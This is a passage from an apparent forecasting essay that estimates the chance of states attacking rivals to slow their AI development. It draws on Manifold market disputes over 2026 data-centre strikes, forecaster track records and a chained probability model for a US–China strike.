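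The best argument for resolving the question as yes rests on the IRGC's statement of 31 March. Under the fine print in Manifold's copy of the question, the "development or possession of powerful AI systems" counts as an advance. The IRGC threatened American companies, and later claimed to have attacked one, partly because it believed that American AI was choosing whom to kill. It therefore linked its threat explicitly to AI, and it was able to carry the threat out. But the IRGC objected to the killings, and it promised worse attacks if they continued, not if American AI kept improving. It would presumably have made the same threat if human analysts had picked the targets using ordinary software.

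Zolfaghari's threat to Stargate UAE more clearly fails to qualify, even though it named an AI data centre and came from a general. It was a promise to retaliate, and the question's fine print excludes purely defensive threats. If Zolfaghari had instead demanded that the UAE stop building the campus because of the computing power it would give the United States, the question could have resolved yes on the threat alone. Wartime governments make many threats and have little reason to word them carefully, which makes a yes of this kind more likely.

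### What traders disputed

The strike on Sharif was harder to classify in Manifold's markets, where the wording about motive is looser. In the market on attacks "to oppose AI development", one trader argued that the strike met the written description. Another replied that the attackers were not concerned about the dangers of AI and only wanted to hit Iran's capabilities. The market's creator leaned towards the first view, writing that the attack did oppose AI development, "just specifically Iranian AI development", but did not settle the matter.

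The creator's reading assumes a motive that the evidence leaves uncertain. A third trader asked how large the GPU facility was and whether the attackers would have hit the building even without it. Those are the right questions for judging motive, but nobody in the discussion could answer them.

The same creator also considered an attack in San Francisco that month, in which a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The creator accepted the motive because the suspect's blog discussed the risk that AI could cause human extinction, but thought the damage too minor to count. The Tehran strike did enough damage, but its motive was unclear.

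Traders in the Manifold market on an airstrike before 2035 argued over its exclusion for existing conflicts that hit "lots of things, including datacenters". The trader who favoured a yes thought this excluded only incidental damage, and argued that the computing centre was plainly a chosen target and that the attackers had spent the first weeks of the war mostly on air defences. Opponents answered that, on that reading, strikes on data centres in Ukraine would have counted years earlier. One added that the United States and Israel seemed to be running out of targets and would hit almost anything of value. The opponents have the better case, because the campaign also hit some 30 universities, which fits the exclusion's description of a conflict that hits many things. The market was still open on 9 May, at 68%.

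Manifold's market on whether an AI data centre will be bombed before 2027 explicitly excludes the March strikes, because the AWS sites were for general cloud computing. Its rules don't clearly exclude the strike on Sharif, which would count if credible sources reported that the site housed dense AI hardware. The market price was only 7% on 13 June, two months after that strike, so the few traders evidently did not expect it to count.

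A fourth market covers physical attacks against data centres that host AI. The damage required is small, either more than 24 hours of downtime or repairs costing over $50,000, and the AWS strikes easily exceeded it. But Manifold's criteria also require that at least half of the site's computing be for AI and that the attackers wanted to limit AI's risks, and there is no evidence of either.

### What the war changes for forecasts

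Data centres are now ordinary targets in war. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, they are attractive because they are large, immobile, expensive and dependent on power and water supplies that an enemy can also hit. Their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, points out that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline, and he expects such attacks to become more common. The probability that someone will bomb a data centre by 2030 should therefore be close to the probability of another war in a region that has them.

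A few cheap drones put two sites mostly out of action for more than six months. This doesn't show that a similar attack would delay a rival's AI by six months, because Amazon could move its customers elsewhere and the war made repairs harder. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably finish repairs faster.

Future targets may be harder to destroy. The UAE had planned a single AI campus of 10 square miles, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. Anonymous sources told Reuters that after the attacks the UAE began to consider a network of sites across the country, some underground or inside mountains, with their own air defences (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

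The estimated rate of attacks meant to stop a rival's AI depends on whether a forecaster counts the Sharif strike as one. Under the Jeffreys rule, counting it raises the total from half an event to one and a half over the same period, which triples the estimated yearly rate. The evidence of motive is too weak to justify that increase. A cautious forecaster might count the strike as a fraction of an event, equal to the probability that the attackers chose the building because of its AI work.

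Even if the motive were confirmed, the Sharif strike would not be a case of a state starting a war over AI. The war was already five weeks old and had begun over Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and government. Britain's bombing of Germany's rocket researchers in 1943 also came during a war that had begun for other reasons. In addition, the 2026 targets were in Iran, the UAE and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, most American and Chinese data centres will probably be inside those countries' own borders, where only "the most aggressive strategic attacks" could reach them.

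## What forecasters have estimated, and how reliable it is

Published probabilities for attacks or threats over AI range from 7% to 89%. The four in the table are prices from Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana. Readers treat the price of a "yes" share as a probability.

| Event | Price | Date | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state attacks or threatens another explicitly over its AI, before 2030 | 59% | 30 October 2025 | 10 | 640 |
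| Anyone physically attacks a data centre to oppose AI development, by 2030 | 89% | 19 April 2026 | 21 | About 3,000 |
| An airstrike hits a data centre, outside a wider existing conflict, before 2035 | 68% | 9 May 2026 | 70 | About 7,400 |
| Anyone bombs an AI data centre before 2027 | 7% | 13 June 2026 | 3 | 130 |

The first estimate also includes threats, and the other three include attackers with no ties to any government, so none of them is the probability that a state will attack a rival to slow its AI.

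### Reading the four prices

The 59% comes from a Manifold market on how Metaculus will resolve its question 31331, not from Metaculus's own forecast. It was also out of date when it was quoted. The market showed 59%, ten traders and 640 mana on both 13 September and 30 October 2025, so nobody had traded for almost seven weeks.

A price like this should fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. Solving the earlier formula for the rate gives

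r = −ln(1 − P)/T

where P is the price and T is the time left in years. In September 2025 there were 4.3 years to go, so 59% implied a yearly rate of about 0.21. With 3.07 years left on 5 December 2026, the same rate gives 47%. The year's attacks on data centres and the public talk of bombing Chinese ones might justify a higher figure, but a price from 2025 can't take account of them.

Someone could accept even the 59% and still think war over AI very unlikely, because that figure includes threats. If the chance of an attack were 3%, the other 56 points would have to come from threats that nobody carried out. That seems high for explicit threats from senior officials, given how few Horschig found in eight decades of nuclear history, though leniently counting a president's remarks as threats could account for much of the gap.

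The 89% price on Manifold largely reflects how people expected the market's creator to rule on an event that had already happened, the April 2026 airstrike on Sharif University's computing centre. After the strike, one trader argued that it had settled the question and bet 1,000 mana on yes, about a third of everything traded. The rules are also generous, because the creator had said in November 2025 that a serious attack could count even if guards stopped it or the missile missed.

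The remaining two prices, both from Manifold, are 7% and 68%, and their deadlines account for most of the gap. The 7% market covered just over half a year, and the 68% market covered more than eight and a half. Both prices imply about 0.13 events a year. The close match is partly luck, since one market counts bombings in any war and the other excludes strikes that belong to a wider conflict. Still, the gap between the prices is not good evidence that one group of traders was more alarmed than the other.

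### Thin trading and play money

Total trading on the Metaculus mirror was less than the 1,000 mana Manifold gives each new user, so a single new user could have set the price.

The arithmetic is simple. Manifold's prices come from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of yes and no shares and sells to anyone. In the simplest version, the program keeps the number of yes shares multiplied by the number of no shares constant, and the price of yes is the no shares' fraction of the pool. A pool with 1,000 of each starts at 50%. If someone spends M mana on yes, the pool gains M no shares and its yes shares fall to 1,000²/(1,000 + M), so the new price is

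(1,000 + M)² / [(1,000 + M)² + 1,000²]

A bet of 200 mana moves the price from 50% to 59%, and 2,000 mana moves it to 90%. Other traders would soon correct a careless bet in a busy market, but it may go uncorrected for months in a market with three traders. Kendiukhov, who created two markets on military operations to slow down AI, warns that many such markets are not liquid.

Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is too high on a question that won't resolve until 2030 or 2035, because the trade would tie up their mana for years and they can buy little with the winnings.

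*A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement*, written from inside Manifold, cites an analysis showing that the company's market prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. This is good evidence about Manifold's markets as a group, but much weaker evidence about a handful of markets with few traders, disputed rules and deadlines years away.

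Markets that use real money attract far more trading. Bettors on Polymarket, the best-known of these markets, staked $425.4 million on geopolitics in the week ending 1 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026). Analysts flagged suspicious trades that week. Insiders can make a price more accurate, but they also take money from other traders, who may then stop trading.

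Even a heavily traded prediction market can provide little information about timing. On 23 February, after more than $372 million of trading, Polymarket's traders gave a 13% chance of an American strike on Iran by 27 February, bne IntelliNews reported in *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). The war began on 28 February, so the traders who bet against a strike by the 27th were right, and one case can't show that 13% was a bad estimate.

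### What surveys have asked

Expert surveys have covered related questions but have not estimated how likely states are to use force to stop a rival's AI development. The questionnaire for *AI and the Next Global Order*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, lists a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China as a possible turning point. CFR asked respondents to assume such a conflict and say how it would change who has advanced AI and how well governments manage it. More than 80% of the 350 foreign policy experts CFR surveyed expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. They thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely route to a binding agreement. If they are right, the main peaceful alternative to force depends on the United States and China, which are also the governments most likely to consider using force.

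National security professionals seem worried about AI itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents had worked in the Defense Department. Some respondents may one day advise on a strike, but fear of a catastrophe could lead them to favour an agreement as easily as an attack.

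*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small experiment that asked about force. Its 42 participants were recruited from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them read a story about a crisis between the United States and China, and 38% of those readers (about eight of 21) authorised a military strike. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. They were also playing a role and faced no consequences for their choice. The result shows that people who take AI seriously can imagine ordering a strike, but it is not evidence of what a president would do.

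Delaney's estimates for the MAIM thesis, given earlier, are more useful because they treat each step separately, but they come from a single analyst.

### Forecasts of related events

Forecasters have paid much more attention to wars that might involve AI only indirectly. Three sources cover Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes prices from Manifold, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nuclear experts, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a crowd forecast. For the years after AGI, the estimates come from the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* and a companion question by Aldred (2024).

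| Event | Period | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | By the end of 2027 | 22% | Manifold traders |
| China invades Taiwan | Before 2030 | 37% | Manifold traders |
| China invades Taiwan | By 2030 | 25% | Median nuclear expert, 2024 |
| China invades, blockades or attacks Taiwan's main island | December 2025 to May 2026 | 1% | RAND crowd, December 2025 |
| World War III | Within five years of AGI | 10% | 36 Metaculus forecasters, November 2024 |
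| World War III | Within five years of AGI | 8% | Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 |
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds | Five years after AGI | 30% | Metaculus forecasters, October 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Before 2045 | 5%, 1% and 10% | Medians of 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and a sample of the US public, 2024 |

The Taiwan figures don't fit together easily. A 1% chance in six months is about 2% a year, or only 8% by the start of 2030, even though the RAND question also includes blockades. The risk would have to rise steeply after mid-2026 to reach 25% or 37%. Some forecasters expect that, because China's military is supposed to be ready for a Taiwan war by 2027. A simpler explanation is that the forecasts came from different groups of people. The person who quoted Manifold's 22% thought it was a bit high and had bet against it.

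A war over Taiwan would also affect the chance of a later war over AI. The Taiwan war would almost certainly slow AI progress by cutting off the supply of chips, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. A rival would then take longer to get close to superintelligence, but the two governments would be far more hostile to each other by then.

A state could use force over AI without starting a world war, for example in a single night of bombing, and a world war could start over something else, such as the Baltic states. In the two Metaculus questions on life after AGI, forecasters gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence would stop working and only an 8% chance of a world war, so they evidently thought deterrence could fail without one. MAIM's supporters would find the 30% estimate more relevant, since a threat to a state's arsenal gives it a reason to strike.

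Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at a fifth of the experts' figure. Williams and colleagues found that people with higher estimates often mentioned ongoing military conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons and weaker arms control. People with lower estimates stressed how long deterrence has worked, in effect starting from the base rate. The median expert also thought that an invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk.

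Newspapers often report another kind of survey result, the share of people who think an event is likely, as if it were the event's probability. The share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024, but that doesn't mean the chance of nuclear war was 67%. If everyone surveyed thought the chance was 40%, the share calling it more likely than not would be zero. The same caution applies to surveys such as the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, in which nearly 450 experts described the world they expected in ten years. Its summary picture includes a conflict over Taiwan that "turns hot and threatens world war", but that picture combines many answers and has no single probability.

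### Forecasters' track records

Superforecasters became known for beating both experts and intelligence analysts in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project. Most of the questions covered about the next year, and accuracy is best documented for horizons under two years. Forecasts for January 2030 and January 2035 now have horizons of three and eight years.

Evidence about longer horizons is rare, because forecasts must be recorded years before they can be scored. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which could not be judged until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. That is mildly encouraging for questions about AI programmes, which resemble nuclear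 programmes more than borders. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

Nuclear experts have tended to give high probabilities for rare disasters. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. None occurred, but this doesn't prove them wrong, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. Low forecasts are also hard to check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a 4% chance of a major AI-enabled state cyberattack on a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026. None happened, but a forecast of 1% or 10% would have looked just as good. Events with a 4% chance happen on average once in 25 such questions, so nobody can yet tell whether low forecasts about AI and war are accurate.

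Forecasters' record on AI itself is much easier to judge, and it is poor. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and only company leaders overestimated it, slightly. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

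The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 people who, in spring 2026, repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier of how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20. The median forecast for AGI, by a demanding definition, was still 2050. The panel underestimated AI progress so recently that it may well be doing so again.

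Correcting this error raises the forecast of an attack because it makes AGI more likely to be near. The forecaster in the background section gives a 10% chance of an attack if AGI is near and 1% if it isn't. With a 25% chance that AGI will be near, the overall chance of an attack is a little over 3%. Doubling that 25% to 50% raises the overall chance to 5.5%. The increase is substantial, but the forecast stays low because someone who misjudged the technology hasn't necessarily misjudged how governments would respond to it.

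More discussion may not resolve the disagreement between forecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The case for expecting a war over superintelligence is such an argument, so the two groups would probably disagree about it for the same reasons.

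### Problems with conditional forecasts

Many of the most useful questions about force over AI are conditional, and people find conditional questions hard to answer. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. At first, participants often gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their own other estimates.

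As in the earlier flood example, a coherent overall probability is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the condition is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some earlier event at 20%. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. Few people do this calculation in their heads. Someone who says that a rival getting close to superintelligence would greatly raise the chance of war must also accept that, if the rival never gets close, the chance is lower than their overall figure.

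McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. The ranking accounts for how likely each event is, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The popular questions tend to be about things that matter in themselves. By that logic, forecasters might learn more from a question about whether a government has formally warned that a rival's AI threatens its nuclear arsenal than from another market on bombing data centres. The nine-fold figure is rough, because it comes from only eight forecasters, who worked fast on very unlikely and distant events.

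Forecasts can depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and at 5% if it progresses rapidly. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Nobody has shown that the chance of states using force over AI rises by similar multiples, but a forecast that doesn't specify the pace of AI averages over scenarios about as different as these.

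*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions because officials can learn little from a single estimate, such as a 20% chance of some event, about whether their actions would change that chance. Separate estimates of the chance of an attack with and without an inspection agreement would be more useful to them.

### A workshop that combined the two methods

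*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a forecasting exercise run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that used both reference classes and a conditional question. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours estimating how likely the US government was to lead the project that first built "AIR-10", an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Leading the project meant deciding when training started and stopped, and acquiring the finished model for government use. The question applied only if somebody in the United States built the first such system by 2035.

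Before the participants answered, the organisers showed them how often the government had led comparable projects. The rate ranged from 23% for past AI breakthroughs to 78% for technological megaprojects, according to the full report. The participants then followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which is meant to let people share evidence without simply copying the most confident person.

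The participants' average estimate was 34%, much nearer to the rate for AI than to the rate for megaprojects. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. The average 90% range was 11% to 61%, so the participants knew that the reference classes left the answer very uncertain. They also gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project if it happened. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance that a military-controlled project builds the first AIR-10, which would probably alarm Beijing most.

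The 34% is conditional on an American AIR-10 being built by 2035. If the chance of that were 50%, the chance that the government will build AIR-10 by then would be 17%. Todd's findings are a reason to raise the 50%, but they have no direct bearing on the 34%.

The same design would work for a question about the use of force. Organisers could show participants the attack rates for nuclear programmes, for technology races between major powers and for nuclear-armed targets, then ask for the chance of an attack by 2035 if a rival builds AIR-10 first. That condition is easier to define than being "close to superintelligence", but a foreign government might not learn for months that a rival had met it.

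## Why many estimates come out low but not negligible

The published forecasts combine different kinds of events, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of an actual attack from separate inputs. The estimate below is illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different inputs. It covers armed attacks by one state on another that aim to slow or stop the target's AI development. Threats, cyberattacks and covert sabotage don't count. An attack during a war that began for other reasons counts only if the attacker openly gives AI as the reason for that attack. The two forecast periods both start on 5 December 2026, and they end on 1 January 2030 and 1 January 2035.

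### Three reference classes

The nuclear record gives very different starting points, depending on which attacks the forecaster counts.

| Reference class | Yearly rate | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks on nuclear programmes, in war and peace | 0.081 | 22% | 48% |
| Peacetime attacks only | 0.047 | 13% | 31% |
| Peacetime attacks on two nuclear-armed great powers | 0.002 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

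The estimate in the bottom row adds the Jeffreys half-event to a record with no attacks, then doubles the resulting rate because both the United States and China are possible targets. The highest estimate for 2030 is more than 30 times the lowest.

When reference classes disagree this much, "you need to do some more thinking", according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023).

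The reference classes give different estimates mainly because they cover different targets. The top two rows count attacks anywhere in the world on any of three or four active nuclear programmes, nearly all of them in countries much weaker than the attacker. The bottom row covers only targets that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Averaging the three rows would give about 12% by 2030, but that figure would not describe any real rivalry. It makes more sense to split the event into separate routes and estimate each one from similar historical cases.

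### A peacetime strike between the United States and China

Four things would probably have to happen before one of these countries bombed the other over AI. Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | By 2030 | By 2035 | Chance of a strike by 2030 once this step has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country seems close to a decisive lead | 30% | 50% | 2.25% |
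| The other detects this and believes it | 50% | 60% | 4.5% |
| A strike looks useful | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Leaders accept the risk of war | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| **All four** | **0.7%** | **1.4%** | |

The inputs for a decisive lead, 30% and 50%, are a compromise between evidence that AGI may come soon and doubt that it would put one state far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to set the inputs well above what the survey implies. But a decisive lead requires more than AGI, since China is only months behind the United States and theft could close even that gap.

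**Detection and belief.** Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Leaders would have to believe this while the technology was still unfinished. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence, and note that existing measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The probabilities of detection and belief are therefore lower than 70%, but they rise as evidence accumulates.

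A strike has to cause enough delay to justify the attack, and it has to look better than export controls, spying or hacking. In the 2026 model of attacks on compute, a late attack gains at most three years, and almost nothing if the target gives its surviving chips to one company. China would struggle to carry out such an attack, and the United States has little reason to unless it falls behind. Delaney's 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months is much higher than the 30% used here, but it includes cyberattacks. Delaney lists six actions in order of severity, with conventional missile strikes fourth, and he expects the likelihood to drop greatly from the top of the list to the bottom.

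**Accepting the risk.** In four rivalries, governments considered attacking a nuclear-armed or great-power target and none did, which gives an estimated strike rate of 10%. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they say either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states will accept substantial harm to themselves to attack a nuclear programme they consider a serious threat, although none of the targets in their data had nuclear weapons. These arguments justify raising the estimate from 10% to 15%.

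The results, 0.7% and 1.4%, are close to the base rates of 0.6% and 1.6% for two nuclear-armed great powers. This match is only weak support for the results, because the last input comes partly from the same history as the base rates.

The right-hand column shows how a conditional forecast can be several times the overall one. The chance of a strike by 2030 is 0.7% overall, but 2.25% if one country seems close to a decisive lead and 4.5% if the other also believes it. If a strike can't happen without a condition, the conditional forecast is the overall one divided by the probability of that condition. The first condition has a 30% chance by 2030, which makes the conditional forecast about 3.3 times the overall one. By 2035 the same condition has a 50% chance, so the conditional forecast, 2.7%, is only twice the overall one. Two people who agree on every input could therefore quote 15% and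 0.7%, if one is estimating the chance that a president presented with a strike plan would approve it and the other is estimating the chance of a strike in the next three years.

### A strike on a weaker state's AI project

The best reference class for weaker targets is peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes, which occurred at a rate of about 0.013 per programme-year. It is hard to estimate how many AI programmes will frighten a stronger rival as much as those nuclear programmes did, and there is no clear example at present. Most weaker states also import their chips, so a worried supplier can usually stop selling to them instead of bombing them.

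That could change as dangerous capabilities become cheaper. Suppose an average of 0.25 such programmes exist until 2030 (for example, one programme that exists for a quarter of the time) and an average of 0.5 exist over the following five years. The exposure is then about 0.77 programme-years by 2030, which gives a 1.0% chance of an attack by then, and about 3.27 programme-years by 2035, which gives a 4.2% chance.

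An attacker would probably target a state that it has already fought and that has all its AI chips on one campus, much as Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps consider past fighting between the two states typically necessary for an attack. Most pairs of states have never fought, which is another reason to assume a small exposure.

Great powers might join such a fight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more frequent and intense wars among weaker states are likely to raise the chance of great-power conflict as AI advances, but adds that escalation through proxies may have a small effect. The estimate here excludes that effect.

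### An attack during a war that began for other reasons

A war over Taiwan is the most worrying case. Forecasts of a Chinese attack by 2030 range from roughly 8% to 37%, and the United States might not join the fighting. Suppose the chance of a US-China war is 8% by 2030 and 20% by 2035, and the chance that one country in such a war strikes the other's AI facilities and openly says it wants to slow its rival's AI is 15%. This adds 1.2 percentage points to the estimate for 2030 and 3.0 to the estimate for 2035.

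The 15% reflects considerations on both sides. The Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States bombed Iraq's, when they were already at war with those countries. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. On the other hand, bombing a nuclear power's home territory would still be extremely dangerous, and an attacker could justify the strike by citing the site's military work, without mentioning AI progress.

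Other wars are more common but less likely to qualify. Attackers have hit data centres in two wars since the start of 2022, in Ukraine and in the fighting with Iran (counting 2025 and 2026 as one conflict), or about 0.4 wars a year. None of the attackers is known to have said the aim was to slow AI. If 1% of such wars produced an attack that was openly about AI, the yearly rate would be 0.004, giving a 1.2% chance by 2030 and 3.2% by 2035. The 1% is a guess, since two wars are too few to establish a rate that low. At 5%, the chance by 2030 would be about 6%.

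### The combined estimate

| Route | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime strike between the United States and China | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Peacetime strike on a weaker state's AI project | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Attack in another war, openly justified by AI | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| **At least one of these** | **4%** | **11%** |

The total for 2035 is slightly less than the sum of the rows because more than one of these attacks could happen.

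More than half of the total comes from wars that would have happened anyway. Excluding those wars, the chance that a state attacks in peacetime to stop another's AI is 1.7% by 2030 and 5.5% by 2035. These figures are low because the most powerful AI programmes belong to countries that are very dangerous to bomb, and safer targets rarely have a programme worth attacking. They are well above zero because states have attacked feared programmes before, and because a small yearly risk adds up over eight years.

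### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes the inputs for 2030.

| Change | New inputs | US–China strike | Any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Faster AI progress | Chance of a seemingly decisive lead rises to 60%; the number of alarming weaker programmes and the chances of AI-justified wartime attacks double | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Clearer warning | Detection and belief rises to 90% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
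| Working US–China agreement | Decisive lead falls to 10%, useful strike to 15% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Target less able to retaliate | Accepting the risk rises to 33% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Target less threatening | Accepting the risk falls to 7.5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Faster AI progress changes the total most because it affects every route. It might have less effect on a strike between the United States and China than the table implies. If AI improved so quickly that the rival's chance of noticing in time halved, that would cancel the effect of doubling the chance of a decisive lead. According to a RAND study summarised in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a country that is behind after a breakthrough may think it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but an attack would be more likely if AI improved itself and quickly changed the military balance.

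Clearer warning raises the estimate because it removes a reason not to act. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk war if the rival's best AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI in ever faster cycles. If the chance that leaders accept the risk also rose to 25%, the US–China figure would rise to 2%. But better monitoring could also show that a rival was not close, which would prevent some attacks.

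*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. An agreement greatly reduces the chance of a strike between its members, but it reduces the total risk much less, because most of that risk comes from other countries and other wars. The total might even rise if Washington and Beijing enforced their agreement by bombing a third country's data centre. Doubling the risk to weaker states to account for this brings the total back up to 4.4%.

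A "less fearsome" target could be less able to hit back or less threatening, and these have opposite effects on the risk of a strike. The 33% in the table is the strike rate among the nine rivalries in which the target was neither nuclear-armed nor a great power. The United States and China are not about to give up their nuclear weapons, so it is more practical to ask whether the leader in AI can make itself less threatening.

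*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that American promises of restraint might prevent an attack, because rivals would be unsure of three things: whether AI can give one country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. If Chinese leaders put these at 60%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the ones before it, they would see a 21% chance of disaster. If American promises halved the last figure, the chance would fall to 10.5%. Leaders who would go to war only to avoid a chance of 15% or more would then no longer attack.

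Such promises face the commitment problem. Patell and Guest think this problem would be hard to overcome if a rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, but that many policy measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough.

For the US–China strike alone, the most influential input is whether leaders accept the risk. If it ranges from 3% to 50%, the result for 2030 ranges from 0.1% to 2.3%, a 17-fold difference. Each of the other inputs has a narrower plausible range:

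- a decisive lead, from 10% to 60%, changes the result sixfold
- detection and belief, from 25% to 90%, changes it by a factor of 3.6
- a useful strike, from 10% to 60%, changes it sixfold

Someone who chose the top of all four ranges would get 16%, and someone who chose the bottom would get less than 0.01%, though neither would have to believe anything absurd about any single step. Patell and Guest observe that experts differ dramatically on the likelihood of preventive war, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end and RAND's researchers at the low end. Modest disagreements about each step could explain much of that gap if they all raise or all lower the estimate.

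The 30% chance that a strike looks useful is the input that governments can most easily change through what they build. According to Clark, the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. If this reduced the 30% to 10%, the chance of a US–China strike by 2030 would fall to 0.2%.

### Multiplying too many guesses

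Long chains of probabilities tend to produce estimates that are too low. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing the stages on the way to it, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. The essay's example is Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which listed six stages. Even odds at each stage would give Trump less than a 2% chance, but he won the nomination.

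Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, but people often fail to imagine how those stages would change the situation. A Trump who had won the primaries up to March was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. Similarly, a Chinese government that had concluded that American AI threatened its survival would differ from today's cautious one, so its current caution is a poor guide to whether it would attack.

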